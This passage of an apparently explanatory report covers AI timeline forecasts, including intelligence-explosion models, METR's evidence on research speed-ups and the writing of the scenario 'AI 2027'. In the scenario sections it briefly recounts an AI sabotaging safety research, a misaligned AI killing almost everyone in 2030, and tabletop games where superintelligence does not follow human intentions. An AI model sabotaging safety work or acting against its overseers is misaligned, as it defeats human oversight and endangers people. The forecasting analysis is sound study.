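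The weakness of today's loop is also a poor guide to its strength after full automation, because better AI speeds up only part of the research while people still do much of it. Chan and colleagues assume that after full automation, each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which is equivalent to a 15% gain per point. The loop could therefore become several times stronger as AI takes over the last human tasks. Naam doubts that even fully autonomous research would lead to an intelligence explosion, but his argument depends on diminishing returns, and the evidence on *r* is too weak to settle the question. He acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

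Someone can reject an intelligence explosion and still expect superintelligence soon. Naam expects AI to advance faster than nearly any other technology has. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion but thinks AI will soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects either way. In November, *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) questioned whether the debate about AI safety should centre on an explosion at all.

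### How far SAR is from superintelligence

Even a strong feedback loop takes time to produce a much better AI. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, 17 months of fully automated research doubles training efficiency nine times, a 512-fold gain. That would put the resulting AI about 1.05 points (0.168 × ln 512) above the first automated researchers on Ho and colleagues' capability scale, the same as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

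That might be enough for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), but superintelligence probably requires more. If *r* and λ stayed the same, the next improvement of equal size would take less than seven weeks. Soon after that, the formula gives infinite progress, which is impossible. Chan and colleagues note that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. The length of takeoff therefore depends on whether returns stay high through the second and third improvements of this size, and there is no evidence about returns in that range.

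Better training may not make AI better at everything, though the argument so far assumes it does. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to find better algorithms, from broad ones, which the wider economy needs. The loop requires only the narrow kind, so a company's AI could improve its own training code every week and still be unable to run a department.

AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. In mathematics and programming, models attempt millions of problems and learn from which attempts succeed. Much of AI research can be checked in the same way, by running experiments. It takes longer to check whether an AI gave good advice to a government or chose the right person for a job. Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that companies have narrowed their aim from general intelligence to coding and AI research, and that automating these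 will not be enough to produce general superintelligence. Lambert made a related argument in *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March). He accepted that AI improves itself but expected friction to prevent a fast takeoff.

Forethought gives the best reply to this objection. It argues that a method of learning often transfers very well, though it agrees that a trained model generalises badly. A network trained on chess cannot play Go, but AlphaZero's method masters both games. The Transformer design, which researchers developed for text, also works for images and sound. Evolution shaped human learning for life on the savanna, yet people use it to learn string theory. Automated researchers would therefore have to invent a method that learns a profession from as little experience as a person needs, rather than master every profession themselves.

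These examples are suggestive, but some are weaker evidence than they seem. Chess and Go have clear winners, so AlphaZero is evidence of transfer only between tasks whose results a computer can check. Transformers need enormous amounts of data in each new area. Human learning is the most relevant example, because people learn to make judgments on questions without clear answers. It shows that an efficient method is possible, but not that automated researchers would find one quickly.

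Forethought also expects the first AIs that match human researchers to be much worse than people at learning from little data, and to make up for it with speed, numbers and knowledge. So they would have to invent the ability they most lack. The author is unsure whether better training alone can produce it, but expects some combination of improved training, learning on the job, artificial data and new designs to work, and thinks AI will probably learn from limited data at least as well as people do. If human or automated researchers find such a method early, the step from SAR to TED-AI could take months. Otherwise, companies would have to build training data for one profession after another.

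### Data from outside AI companies

*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, explains why optimists expect AI research to be easier to automate than other fields. Code is simple to check, and the experts who can help train the AI work in the same building as its developers. In most other fields, someone has to go out and collect the data. Biology is an extreme case, because an experiment on living cells can be slow and expensive yet still give an unclear answer.

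Forethought's author thinks a few months of data would be enough for AI to learn most jobs, given an efficient learning method. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have over 300 years of experience to learn from. The author thinks companies' refusal to share what they know is a greater obstacle, since many now insist that AI developers never train on their data. Developers could offer them a very high price, or train a separate model for the sole use of the company that supplied the data. Once one firm in a competitive industry accepted, its rivals would find it hard to refuse. The author guesses that AI would learn most work in such industries within a year of an intelligence explosion.

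Such recordings would mostly show how ordinary people do their jobs. TED-AI has to beat the best experts, which requires data on which decisions turned out well. In some fields, those results take years to appear. Suppose SAR arrives in 2028 and AI then needs five one-year rounds of practice in outside jobs before it surpasses top experts. TED-AI would arrive in 2033 no matter how fast algorithms improved in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this kind of feedback to determine the pace of progress.

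On the other hand, superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, who lack the same data. Doctors don't know the results of trials that haven't been run either, so AI could reason better than any doctor from the existing evidence and still have to wait years for a new drug to pass its trials. Slow experiments are therefore a stronger reason to expect late cures than late superintelligence. They would delay superintelligence mainly in skills that people acquire through long practice and seldom write down, such as negotiating or managing a large organisation.

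### What researchers and forecasters expect

Many AI researchers take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously. Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conclude that preliminary evidence suggests one is possible, but they do not say how likely it is.

Seventeen of the 25 people Field and colleagues interviewed expected automation to follow much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding, then works more independently, and eventually makes scientific discoveries. One professor expected people to become the bottleneck in the end, at which point "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". All but two interviewees were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automated research, but they disagreed widely about when it would come and how fast it would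 be. Seventeen interviewees expected companies or governments to keep the AI systems with the most advanced coding or research skills for their own use, in which case outsiders might not notice when a takeoff began.

These interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many believe in an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 accepted. They found many of the participants through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through recommendations from other participants. People who consider the subject a waste of time were probably less likely to accept. The interviews also took place before most of the acceleration that METR measured.

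The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites more precise odds of 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. Both numbers are medians from a small METR study published in August 2025. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the forecasters were asked whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. If effective compute normally grows 12-fold a year, it would have to grow about 1,700-fold (12 × 12 × 12) in a year. The forecasters were not estimating the chance of superintelligence, or even of an intelligence explosion.

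A threefold acceleration could happen and then fade, so the chance of a lasting explosion should be lower than these odds. But the odds are probably out of date, because the forecasters gave them before AI had clearly sped up research anywhere. By October 2026, METR thought Anthropic was already progressing about twice as fast as before. Even Erdil now puts the chance of an explosion within three years at 10–20%.

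## How much of the gap each assumption explains

Compute, algorithms and automated research affect one another, so none of them accounts for a fixed number of years of the gap. A slowdown in chip supply that delays superintelligence by six years under one set of assumptions may delay it by only a few months under another.

### A worked illustration

Suppose superintelligence needs 7.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more effective compute than the best AI has in January 2027, or roughly 32 million times as much. This figure is invented for the example, and the growth rates are rounded.

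If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, a year. Superintelligence then arrives after just under seven years, at the end of 2033.

In a slow-trend forecast with no treaty or pause, growth slows at the start of 2030 to 1.5-fold a year for compute and 1.8-fold a year for algorithms. AI has gained 3.2 orders of magnitude by then. The remaining 4.3 come at 0.43 a year and take almost ten years, so the forecast date is about 2040.

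Next, suppose that AI doubles the overall pace of progress from the start. The slowdown then delays superintelligence only from mid-2030 to early 2031, because most of the necessary progress happens before growth slows. If the doubled pace then rises smoothly, doubling every year, superintelligence arrives in autumn 2028 and the slowdown comes too late to matter.

The table repeats the calculation for a shorter and a longer distance.

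| Assumptions | 6 orders needed | 7.5 orders needed | 9 orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present growth continues | Mid-2032 | End of 2033 | Spring 2035 |
| Growth slows in 2030 | Spring 2036 | About 2040 | Spring 2043 |
| Doubled pace | Autumn 2029 | Mid-2030 | Early 2031 |
| Doubled pace, and growth slows in 2030 | Autumn 2029 | Early 2031 | End of 2032 |
| Doubled pace that doubles again each year | Summer 2028 | Autumn 2028 | End of 2028 |

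In the middle column, the slowdown delays superintelligence by about six years without automation and by less than one year with it, so the gap between two forecasts can't be divided into fixed shares. If a fast forecaster expects the doubled pace and no slowdown, and a slow forecaster expects the slowdown and no automation, their dates are 9.4 years apart. Starting from the slow forecast, removing the slowdown brings the date forward by 5.9 years, and doubling the pace then brings it forward by another 3.5. In the opposite order, doubling the pace accounts for 8.7 years and removing the slowdown for only 0.7. Both orders are valid, so the slowdown explains either 63% or 8% of the gap, depending on which assumption is changed first.

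The same is true of uncertainty about the distance. Moving from 6 orders of magnitude to 9 adds seven years to the slow forecast but only five months to the fastest one. People who expect a slowdown therefore need a more precise estimate of how hard superintelligence is to reach than people who expect rapid automation.

The example makes automation look easier than it is, because with diminishing returns, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to keep progress at double speed. If AI doubled research effort once and gave no further help, and the returns parameter *r* were 1, algorithms would end up only twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. If efficiency triples every year, that is a lead of less than eight months.

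### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project uses a three-stage model to estimate how AI's contribution grows. It runs the model many times, each time drawing parameter values from ranges it considers plausible, which produces a spread of dates.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC). As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve. The curve levels off slightly above 100%, which guarantees that AI eventually masters every task. Human and AI coders both supply coding labour, but adding more coders brings steeply diminishing returns. Having a hundred times as many coders helps about as much as having coders who work ten times as fast. Coding labour and experiment compute then determine how many useful experiments a company can run. The formula resembles the Cobb-Douglas function but makes the two inputs slightly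 harder to substitute for each other.

In the second stage, AI acquires research taste, which the model measures as the value a researcher gets from each experiment. In the original settings, a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much as the median one. AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. The company's average taste therefore rises slowly while AI replaces its weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on AI's judgement. The stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), whose taste matches the best human's.

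The model multiplies taste by the output of experiments to get total research effort, which makes software more efficient. More efficient software raises effective compute, which improves both coding and taste.

In the third stage, takeoff, the outcome depends, as with *r*, on whether AI researchers improve faster than their problems get harder. Under Eli Lifland's median settings in December 2025, each doubling of software efficiency meant the company needed 24% more research effort to keep up the same pace, but better taste supplied only 19% more. With gains from taste alone, each doubling of research speed would therefore take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, researchers improved faster than their problems got harder, and progress accelerated.

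AI can reach superintelligence even when this loop is too weak to sustain itself, because compute is still growing. With Lifland's settings, the median simulation took about five years to get from AC to superintelligence. It took less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%.

The forecasters expected a faster takeoff than the model predicted. Lifland's median was about two years and Daniel Kokotajlo's about a year and a half. Lifland's main reason was that the model leaves out AI's help with designing chips, manufacturing them and expanding the economy. In August 2026 AI Futures Project changed the model to account for the training that a company has to do before it can use a software improvement, which makes takeoff somewhat slower.

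Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster in that update, handled both problems with rough limits. To represent faster chip production, Halstead gave each simulation's takeoff a maximum length of two years, five years, ten years or infinity, with equal probability. A quarter of the simulations also had a minimum of six months, to represent delays that the model misses. These limits are reasonable guesses, but they mean that much of a takeoff forecast still comes from judgement after the model has run.

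### Which settings move the dates most

The date of AC depends most on whether each doubling of AI's time horizon is easier than the last. Suppose that AC is ten doublings away, the next doubling takes four months, and effective compute grows steadily. AC then arrives in 40 months if every doubling takes equally long, 26 months if each takes 10% less time than the one before, and 64 months if each takes 10% more. The recent trend can look much the same in all three cases because the differences mostly appear later.

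This one setting could move AC from 2028 to 2049 in the full model, according to Thomas Kwa's February 2026 research note for METR, *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa doubts that anyone can estimate the setting well, because time horizon is too poorly defined. For instance, it is unclear how much help a manager can give an AI on a three-year project before the work no longer counts as the AI's own.

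The AC date also depends heavily on how fast the time horizon is doubling now and how long a horizon AC requires. These two settings can partly offset the effect of choosing a steady or an accelerating trend. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend with a steady one, which moved AC from 2029 to 2034. Using the shorter doubling time of recent models, about four months, brought it back to 2030.

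After AC, the most influential setting is how quickly AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows. At least six others can stretch the period from AC to superintelligence beyond six and a half years. They include AI's research taste when AC arrives and how much research would slow with a tenth of the experiment compute. Another is the speed of research if coding labour were unlimited, which is highly uncertain, with the authors' 90% interval running from 2 to 201 times.

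AI Futures Project reports preliminary results on taste from P-Zero Research, which found Claude Opus 5 about equal to expert humans at judging research on tasks with checkable answers. In response, Lifland raised his estimate of how fast taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, while Kokotajlo left his at 3. Taste in choosing a research programme is harder to test because the programme's value may take years to emerge.

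Compute growth affects both the date of AC and the time from AC to superintelligence. One of the model's developers delayed AC to around the start of 2040 in two ways, first by making later doublings harder and then by lengthening the present doubling time. Both times, superintelligence followed about 4.2 years after AC, compared with as little as 2.7 years when AC came earlier. The developer attributed the difference to compute growing more slowly by 2040. A forecaster who moves AC back by ten years therefore can't assume that the time from AC to superintelligence stays the same.

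### A five-year gap within one team

The AI Futures Project has published something close to a division of a gap by cause. Its older model, which it built for the scenario *AI 2027*, put the superhuman coder in January 2027 with median settings. This milestone resembles AC but is somewhat more demanding. The new model put it in December 2031. The same people made both models, only eight months apart, and they attributed the difference to four changes:

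| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it automates coding | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and human staff | 1 year |
| Experiment compute becomes an input to research | 1 year |

The largest change came partly from correcting a mistake. The older model unintentionally assumed that a company with permanently doubled research speed would improve its software twice as fast forever. The new model includes diminishing returns. The older model also assumed that too much of AI's help would come too early.

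As in the illustration, the four delays might have been different sizes if the authors had made the changes in another order. But the table suggests that forecasters could disagree by five years without having different evidence or temperaments. The authors said that improvements to the model had changed their views more than the new evidence had.

Other models' forecasts have changed because of new evidence. Tom Davidson's *Full Takeoff Model* originally forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than he had assumed, and updating the growth rates alone moves the forecast roughly a decade earlier, to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Epoch AI's GATE model, which also includes AI's effects on the wider economy, gives 2034 with its median settings.

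### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa wanted to know whether the AI Futures Model's conclusions depend on its complexity. The simpler model in the METR note has 8 parameters instead of 33 and makes no use of time horizon. Its central formula is:

research output = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ

Here *L* is human labour, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI has automated. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute contribute. People work only on the remaining tasks, and AI is so fast that they never have to wait for it. They therefore get through twice as much if AI automates half of the tasks, and a hundred times as much if it automates 99%.

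Research output improves software, with diminishing returns, and *f* rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Kwa assumes that, as of January 2026, AI had automated between a quarter and a half of research tasks and software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, when its growth drops to about twofold a year and then continues to fall gradually.

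In the median simulation, AI automates more than 99% of AI research in late 2032. By 2035, most simulations have produced 300 to 3,000 times as much research output as at the start. Kwa puts little weight on the exact date, having built the model in about 15 hours and set most of its parameters by educated guesses.

The model's date depends most on two settings. One is how steeply returns diminish, though even a pessimistic value moves the date only to 2034. The other is how much effective compute has to grow to raise automation from 50% to 73%, which Kwa puts between 4.5-fold and 67-fold. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes 3 to 8.4 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At the model's initial growth rate of 13-fold a year, that would take 2.7 to 7.5 years if automation did not speed anything up.

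The split between labour and compute hardly affects the date, even though much of the debate concerns it. Both inputs grow quickly in the model, so research speeds up regardless of which one matters more. But compute accounts for most of the speedup. With Kwa's exponents, automating 99% of tasks multiplies research output by between 1.6 and 5, while three years of compute growth at 2.6-fold a year multiplies it by between 4 and 13. A lasting collapse in chip investment would therefore delay the model's forecast date more than the weak effect of the labour share suggests.

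Kwa deliberately assumes that AI never fully automates research, that time horizons do not grow at an accelerating rate, and that AI cannot make up for a shortage of work on one task by doing more of another. Each of these assumptions makes the forecast dates later. The Cobb-Douglas formula, however, is slightly more favourable to early dates than the function in the AI Futures Model.

More importantly, the model omits research taste as a separate skill, so it can be used to estimate when AI research will be automated but not the takeoff that follows. If superhuman taste makes research far more efficient, progress after 2032 could be much faster than the model implies. The model also leaves out the economy, so it doesn't account for AI revenue paying for additional chips.

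Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. A wall would mean that growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and companies find neither a better design nor anything new to scale up. This is a persuasive account of what a late forecast for research automation has to assume. It does not rule out a late date for full automation of the economy, so Ege Erdil could accept 99% automation of AI research in 2032 and still keep a median of 2040 for the economy.

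### The April and August updates

The AI Futures Project revised its inputs several times during 2026. Between January and April, Kokotajlo's AC median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). He shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 because METR had published a new version of its time horizon measurements and new models had continued the fast trend. He also reduced his estimate of the time horizon that AC requires, at 80% reliability, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

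The last change removes 1.6 doublings. On a steady trend, that saves about nine months if each doubling takes 5.5 months, but only about six if each takes four. As in the illustration, the time saved by an easier target depends on how fast AI is progressing.

By August the authors were less willing to rely on time horizon, and they added two other ways to estimate when AC will arrive. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Only the part of the uplift above 1 is AI's contribution, so they assume that *uplift minus 1* grows exponentially.

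Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts AC in May 2028, the date Lifland and colleagues obtained. The table changes one estimate at a time.

| Estimate changed | AC arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
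| Present uplift of 1.04 | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months | Early 2030 |
| AC requires an uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |

Setting the present uplift to 1.04 delays AC by only two years, even though Kokotajlo treated that as roughly the lowest plausible value because it came from a METR study that probably underestimated the effect. Doubling the doubling time delays AC by about as much. Disagreement about how much AI helps today therefore matters less than disagreement about whether that help will keep growing exponentially.

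If Kokotajlo's other two estimates stayed the same, the range of 2 to 6 that best fits the evidence from Anthropic in October would give dates between August 2027 and summer 2028. These dates may be slightly too late, since AI probably speeds up coding more than it speeds up research as a whole.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same AC date, which made him more confident. The agreement deserves some weight, but one person chose the parameters for all three, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that its authors may have favoured values that confirmed their views. Those authors also disagreed with one another, although they shared a model and had discussed the same evidence. In August, Kokotajlo's median for AC was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

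*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the pace predicted in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario, published in April 2025, has takeoff begin 21 months later. At 65% of that pace, the wait would be 32 months, so takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. By July, newer data had raised the estimate to about 75%, which puts AC in mid-2027. These dates assume that progress stays at the same fraction of the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in compute and staff to reduce that fraction, before accounting for any speedup from AI.

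### From a 1.7-fold acceleration to a date in 2027

The November revision started from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implied that AI alone had made the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. By this measure, AI was now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

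Lifland and colleagues used six methods to turn this and related evidence into a date for SAR.

| Method | SAR arrives | Includes further speed-up from automation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match 1.7 | February 2027 | Yes |
| Straight-line growth in research taste | July or September 2027 | No |
| Growth in uplift for each point of capability | July or December 2027 | Partly |
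| Davidson's simple model of a software-only singularity | Some time in 2027 | Yes |
| Share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 | No |
| Exponential growth in self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 | No |

The straight-line method assumes that AI's taste keeps improving at its recent rate. It puts SAR in July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in the parameters. Recent progress has been faster than the historical rate, and this alone is enough to bring SAR into 2027, even if AI never speeds up research any further.

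Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index now seems to raise research productivity by a larger factor than before, and the third method extends this pattern. If Anthropic's staff reported their uplift accurately, the method gives December 2027. If AI contributed almost nothing until late 2025, its contribution must have risen more steeply since then, and the method gives July.

Davidson's model predicts superintelligence, rather than SAR, in about a year if a software-only singularity occurs. SAR would have to come before that. Whether such a singularity will occur is very uncertain, because *r* is.

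The two methods that use Anthropic's internal data depend heavily on the shape of the curve. AI completed 1% of research with only high-level supervision in March and 26% in August. A straight line through those shares reaches 100% in November 2027, while an S-shaped curve like Kwa's reaches 99% in April 2027. Neither point is quite SAR, because people would still be supervising the research. Lifland and colleagues think the labour uplift method has errors in both directions, since its assumption of exponential growth may be too cautious and the staff's reports may be too optimistic.

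The earliest date comes from running the existing model and keeping only the simulations in which AI had sped progress up by the right amount in November 2026. In a typical surviving simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September, so it had little further to go. The model also allows automation to keep accelerating progress, which the straight-line method does not. Requiring the simulations to also match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May made the dates later, because the simulations had a steeper rise before that.

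This kind of filter keeps only the most extreme few per cent of simulations and treats 1.7 as a fact, despite the wide range that METR considered possible, so its result is only as reliable as that number. Suppose the chance that AI's contribution had really reached 1.7 was 4% beforehand, and that an assessment like METR's would report such a high figure 90% of the time if it had and 20% of the time if it had not. After the report, the chance would be only about 16%. The two reporting rates are invented, and if the model was wrong, its 4% is unreliable too. The modellers considered several possible faults and could not decide between them.

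If Tadepalli is right about experiment compute, AI's own contribution is closer to 1.4. The filter would then keep more ordinary simulations, and the dates would be later.

How the speed-up grows matters even more than its size. Using the earlier illustration, in which 7.5 orders of magnitude remain in January 2027, the table shows three ways the speed-up's rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November could continue.

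| The speed-up after November 2026 | Superintelligence in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Stays at 1.7 | Early 2031 |
| Rises by another 0.5 every six months | Spring 2029 |
| AI's contribution keeps growing 3.5-fold every six months, as it did from 0.2 to 0.7 | Early 2028 |

All three rows fit the same two measurements. Cotra's simple extrapolation is faster than any of them and puts superintelligence within a year of November 2026 if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz warns that past observations are noisy and that small differences in how quickly progress accelerates can greatly change the date. Two measurements are too few to distinguish a line from an exponential, so much of the three-year spread in the table will remain until there are measurements from 2027.

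These methods all concern SAR. The AI Futures Model estimates when Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive by using a rough formula to convert skill at AI research into skill at everything else, so any evidence of faster research also brings its TED-AI date forward. Someone who accepts the update's earliest SAR date, February 2027, but expects AI to then need five one-year rounds of practice in outside jobs would still put TED-AI in 2032.

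## How timeline scenarios are written

A scenario follows one possible course of events period by period, describing what leads up to each event and how people respond to it. A forecast that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 leaves this out. Scenario writers have to choose a single outcome at each point and make each event follow from the ones before.

*AI 2027* shows how a scenario can connect events. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain comes close to automating coding in early 2027. China then steals the company's model, which cuts OpenBrain's lead to a few months. Employees later find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, and a committee must decide whether to slow down. The theft makes that decision harder because it leaves the committee little time. A list of probabilities could include both the theft and the decision without showing this connection.

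Scenarios can also be more useful to governments than probabilities alone. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance does little to help officials judge whether a policy would change that chance. They recommend that officials prepare for forecast AI developments as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, without first agreeing how likely they are.

### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

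*AI 2027* is the sequel to *What 2026 Looks Like*, which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. More than a year before ChatGPT was released, he predicted models that reason step by step, sweeping controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. Alexander writes in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who didn't notice the earlier scenario's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the next four years.

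Work on the sequel, *AI 2027*, began in early 2024. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then each later period until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again. They extrapolated trends, collected comments from more than 100 people, and had Alexander rewrite the text to make it more engaging.

*AI 2027* also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which 8–14 people play assigned roles for four hours. According to AI Futures Project's *About Us*, the game begins in April 2027 because that is the last point at which the story feels anywhere close to a robust prediction. After that, the games diverge widely. Most end with superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some games and not in others. China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. The later part of *AI 2027* is therefore one of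 many continuations that people reached from the same starting point.

Supplements to AI 2027 contain forecasts of compute, timelines, takeoff, security and the AI's goals. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says that only some of these shaped the story. The compute forecast came early and was used almost directly. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the one it considered most likely, at perhaps 10–20%. The timelines and takeoff forecasts came later and mostly explained the team's reasoning. Moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, since other events in the story depended on the date, so the team kept roughly the same dates even though Kokotajlo's own median had become later by the time of publication.

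Choosing the most likely event at every step also produces a future with unrealistically few surprises. Suppose some kind of shock has a 3% chance of happening each month. In any given month, the most likely outcome is no shock, but the chance of at least one over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is 63%. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few surprises, though critics would have found any additional ones easy to attack.

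In the first ending the team finished, companies keep racing and a misaligned AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The team then wrote a second ending, in which OpenBrain slows down for a few months and switches to a safer way of building AI. They wanted to show what success might require, and worried that a single ending would make them look too confident. They also tried to write a longer slowdown but could not make the geopolitics realistic. Fifteen months later the same group published *AI 2040*, in which the governments agree to a delay of about ten years before AI research is automated. The earlier attempt may have been difficult because its slowdown started so late.

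### How its predictions have fared

AI Futures Project graded its own scenario and estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August 2026, it put the pace at 70–90%. The table compares some of the predictions with what happened.

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company's revenue reaches $18 billion a year in 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
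| An AI company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI was, by October |
| The leading company is 3–9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | 0–2 months, among American companies |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| China merges its main AI projects in mid-2026 | No sign of this by August |
| The leading company can keep out criminal hackers by mid-2026 | Probably not, given what AI agents can now do |
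| The leading company's revenue reaches $55 billion a year in 2026 | Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by September |
| AI makes software progress 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | 1.5 to 2.6 times at Anthropic in October |

The last outcome is calculated from METR's evidence, which suggests that AI has made Anthropic's overall progress 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. If all of that gain came from better algorithms, which normally supply 44–62% of progress, algorithms must have improved 1.5 to 2.6 times as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues used the top of the 1.3 to 1.7 range when they wrote in November that AI was five months ahead of the scenario on this measure. At the bottom, AI would still be short of the scenario's figure for the end of the year.

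The less measurable predictions have done fairly well. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of those for 2025 were on pace, including AI agents that impressed people in demonstrations but remained unreliable. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that contributed to the supplements, compares a passage in which OpenBrain's model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which was announced in April 2026, a few months later than in the story. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality*, an independent tally from the same month, lists 27 of 53 predictions as confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, and four as behind. The rest were still emerging or too early to test.

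Naam's comparison is much less favourable. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths in *AI 2027* are 111 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work and 114 times as long as Google's. But they are only about three times as long as estimates from real benchmark scores, a difference of roughly five months of progress at the recent rate. The rest of the difference comes from the gap Naam found between benchmark scores and real research, which affects any forecast based on benchmarks.

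Most other forecasters underestimated progress, although Todd found that company leaders were a little too optimistic. *AI 2027* also predicted faster progress than occurred, but by less than many critics expected. This is good evidence that its authors understood the trends of 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence about the takeoff, which does not begin until 2027 in the story.

### Starting from a policy

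A scenario can also test a policy proposal. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by AI Futures Project in October 2025, describes a test in which someone tries to write a plausible story where the proposal makes the world better. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether each company or government is acting in its own interests. If nobody can write such a story, the proposal probably has a serious flaw.

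A scenario in which America beats China to AGI has to continue after the victory. If China responds with an emergency programme that will catch up in a year, the American government has to do something with that year, such as sabotage the programme, offer China a licence or simply enjoy the economic growth. Someone who proposes that America should win the race but can't say what it would do with the year has not yet explained what winning would achieve.

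The method changed the group's own plan. A draft of what became *AI 2040* had America and China agree to a pause before either had a superhuman coder. The group then realised that the two countries would need technology to check each other's compliance, and that much of it did not exist. They added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this also changed which policies they considered urgent.

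One reader objected that leaders often act from ego or whim, so a story in which everyone follows their incentives may mislead. The method allows irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it. A more basic limit is that the story tests a policy only against the future its writer imagines. AI Futures Project compares a successful scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid, which is reasonable to require but not enough to win the contract.

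### Starting from a list of parameters

*Scenario planning for AI x-risk* defines scenario planning as evaluating strategies across several plausible futures, so finding the most likely one matters less. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, used this approach between August 2024 and April 2025. Its researchers listed 25 parameters that could affect important decisions about AI, then kept nine that were reasonably independent. They turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast.

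Nine such yes-or-no questions have 512 possible combinations of answers. The researchers discarded those they considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For instance, they did not expect an arms race between America and China unless AI could automate AI research. That assumption alone rules out 128 combinations. They grouped the rest into about ten types of future, wrote a year-by-year story for each and revised the stories with a panel of 20 experts from outside industry.

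The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* has five scenarios with two endings each. In "Take-off", automated research leads to superintelligence. In "Plateau", AI runs short of good training data and investors lose patience. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), uses a similar method and combines six uncertainties into five scenarios.

An outcome's probability can't be inferred from the number of scenarios that include it. The Centre for Future Generations deliberately assigned no likelihoods to its scenarios, and it left out the possibility of powerful open models without large-scale misuse because it was less relevant to policy, "not because it is unlikely". The compute figures are also assumptions that fit each story. The largest training runs initially grow 2.5-fold a year in "Plateau" and 3.5-fold in "Take-off", and growth then slows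 in every scenario. Governments can use such scenarios to check whether a policy would work in very different futures, but not as evidence for one date for superintelligence over another.

### Detail, probability and persuasion

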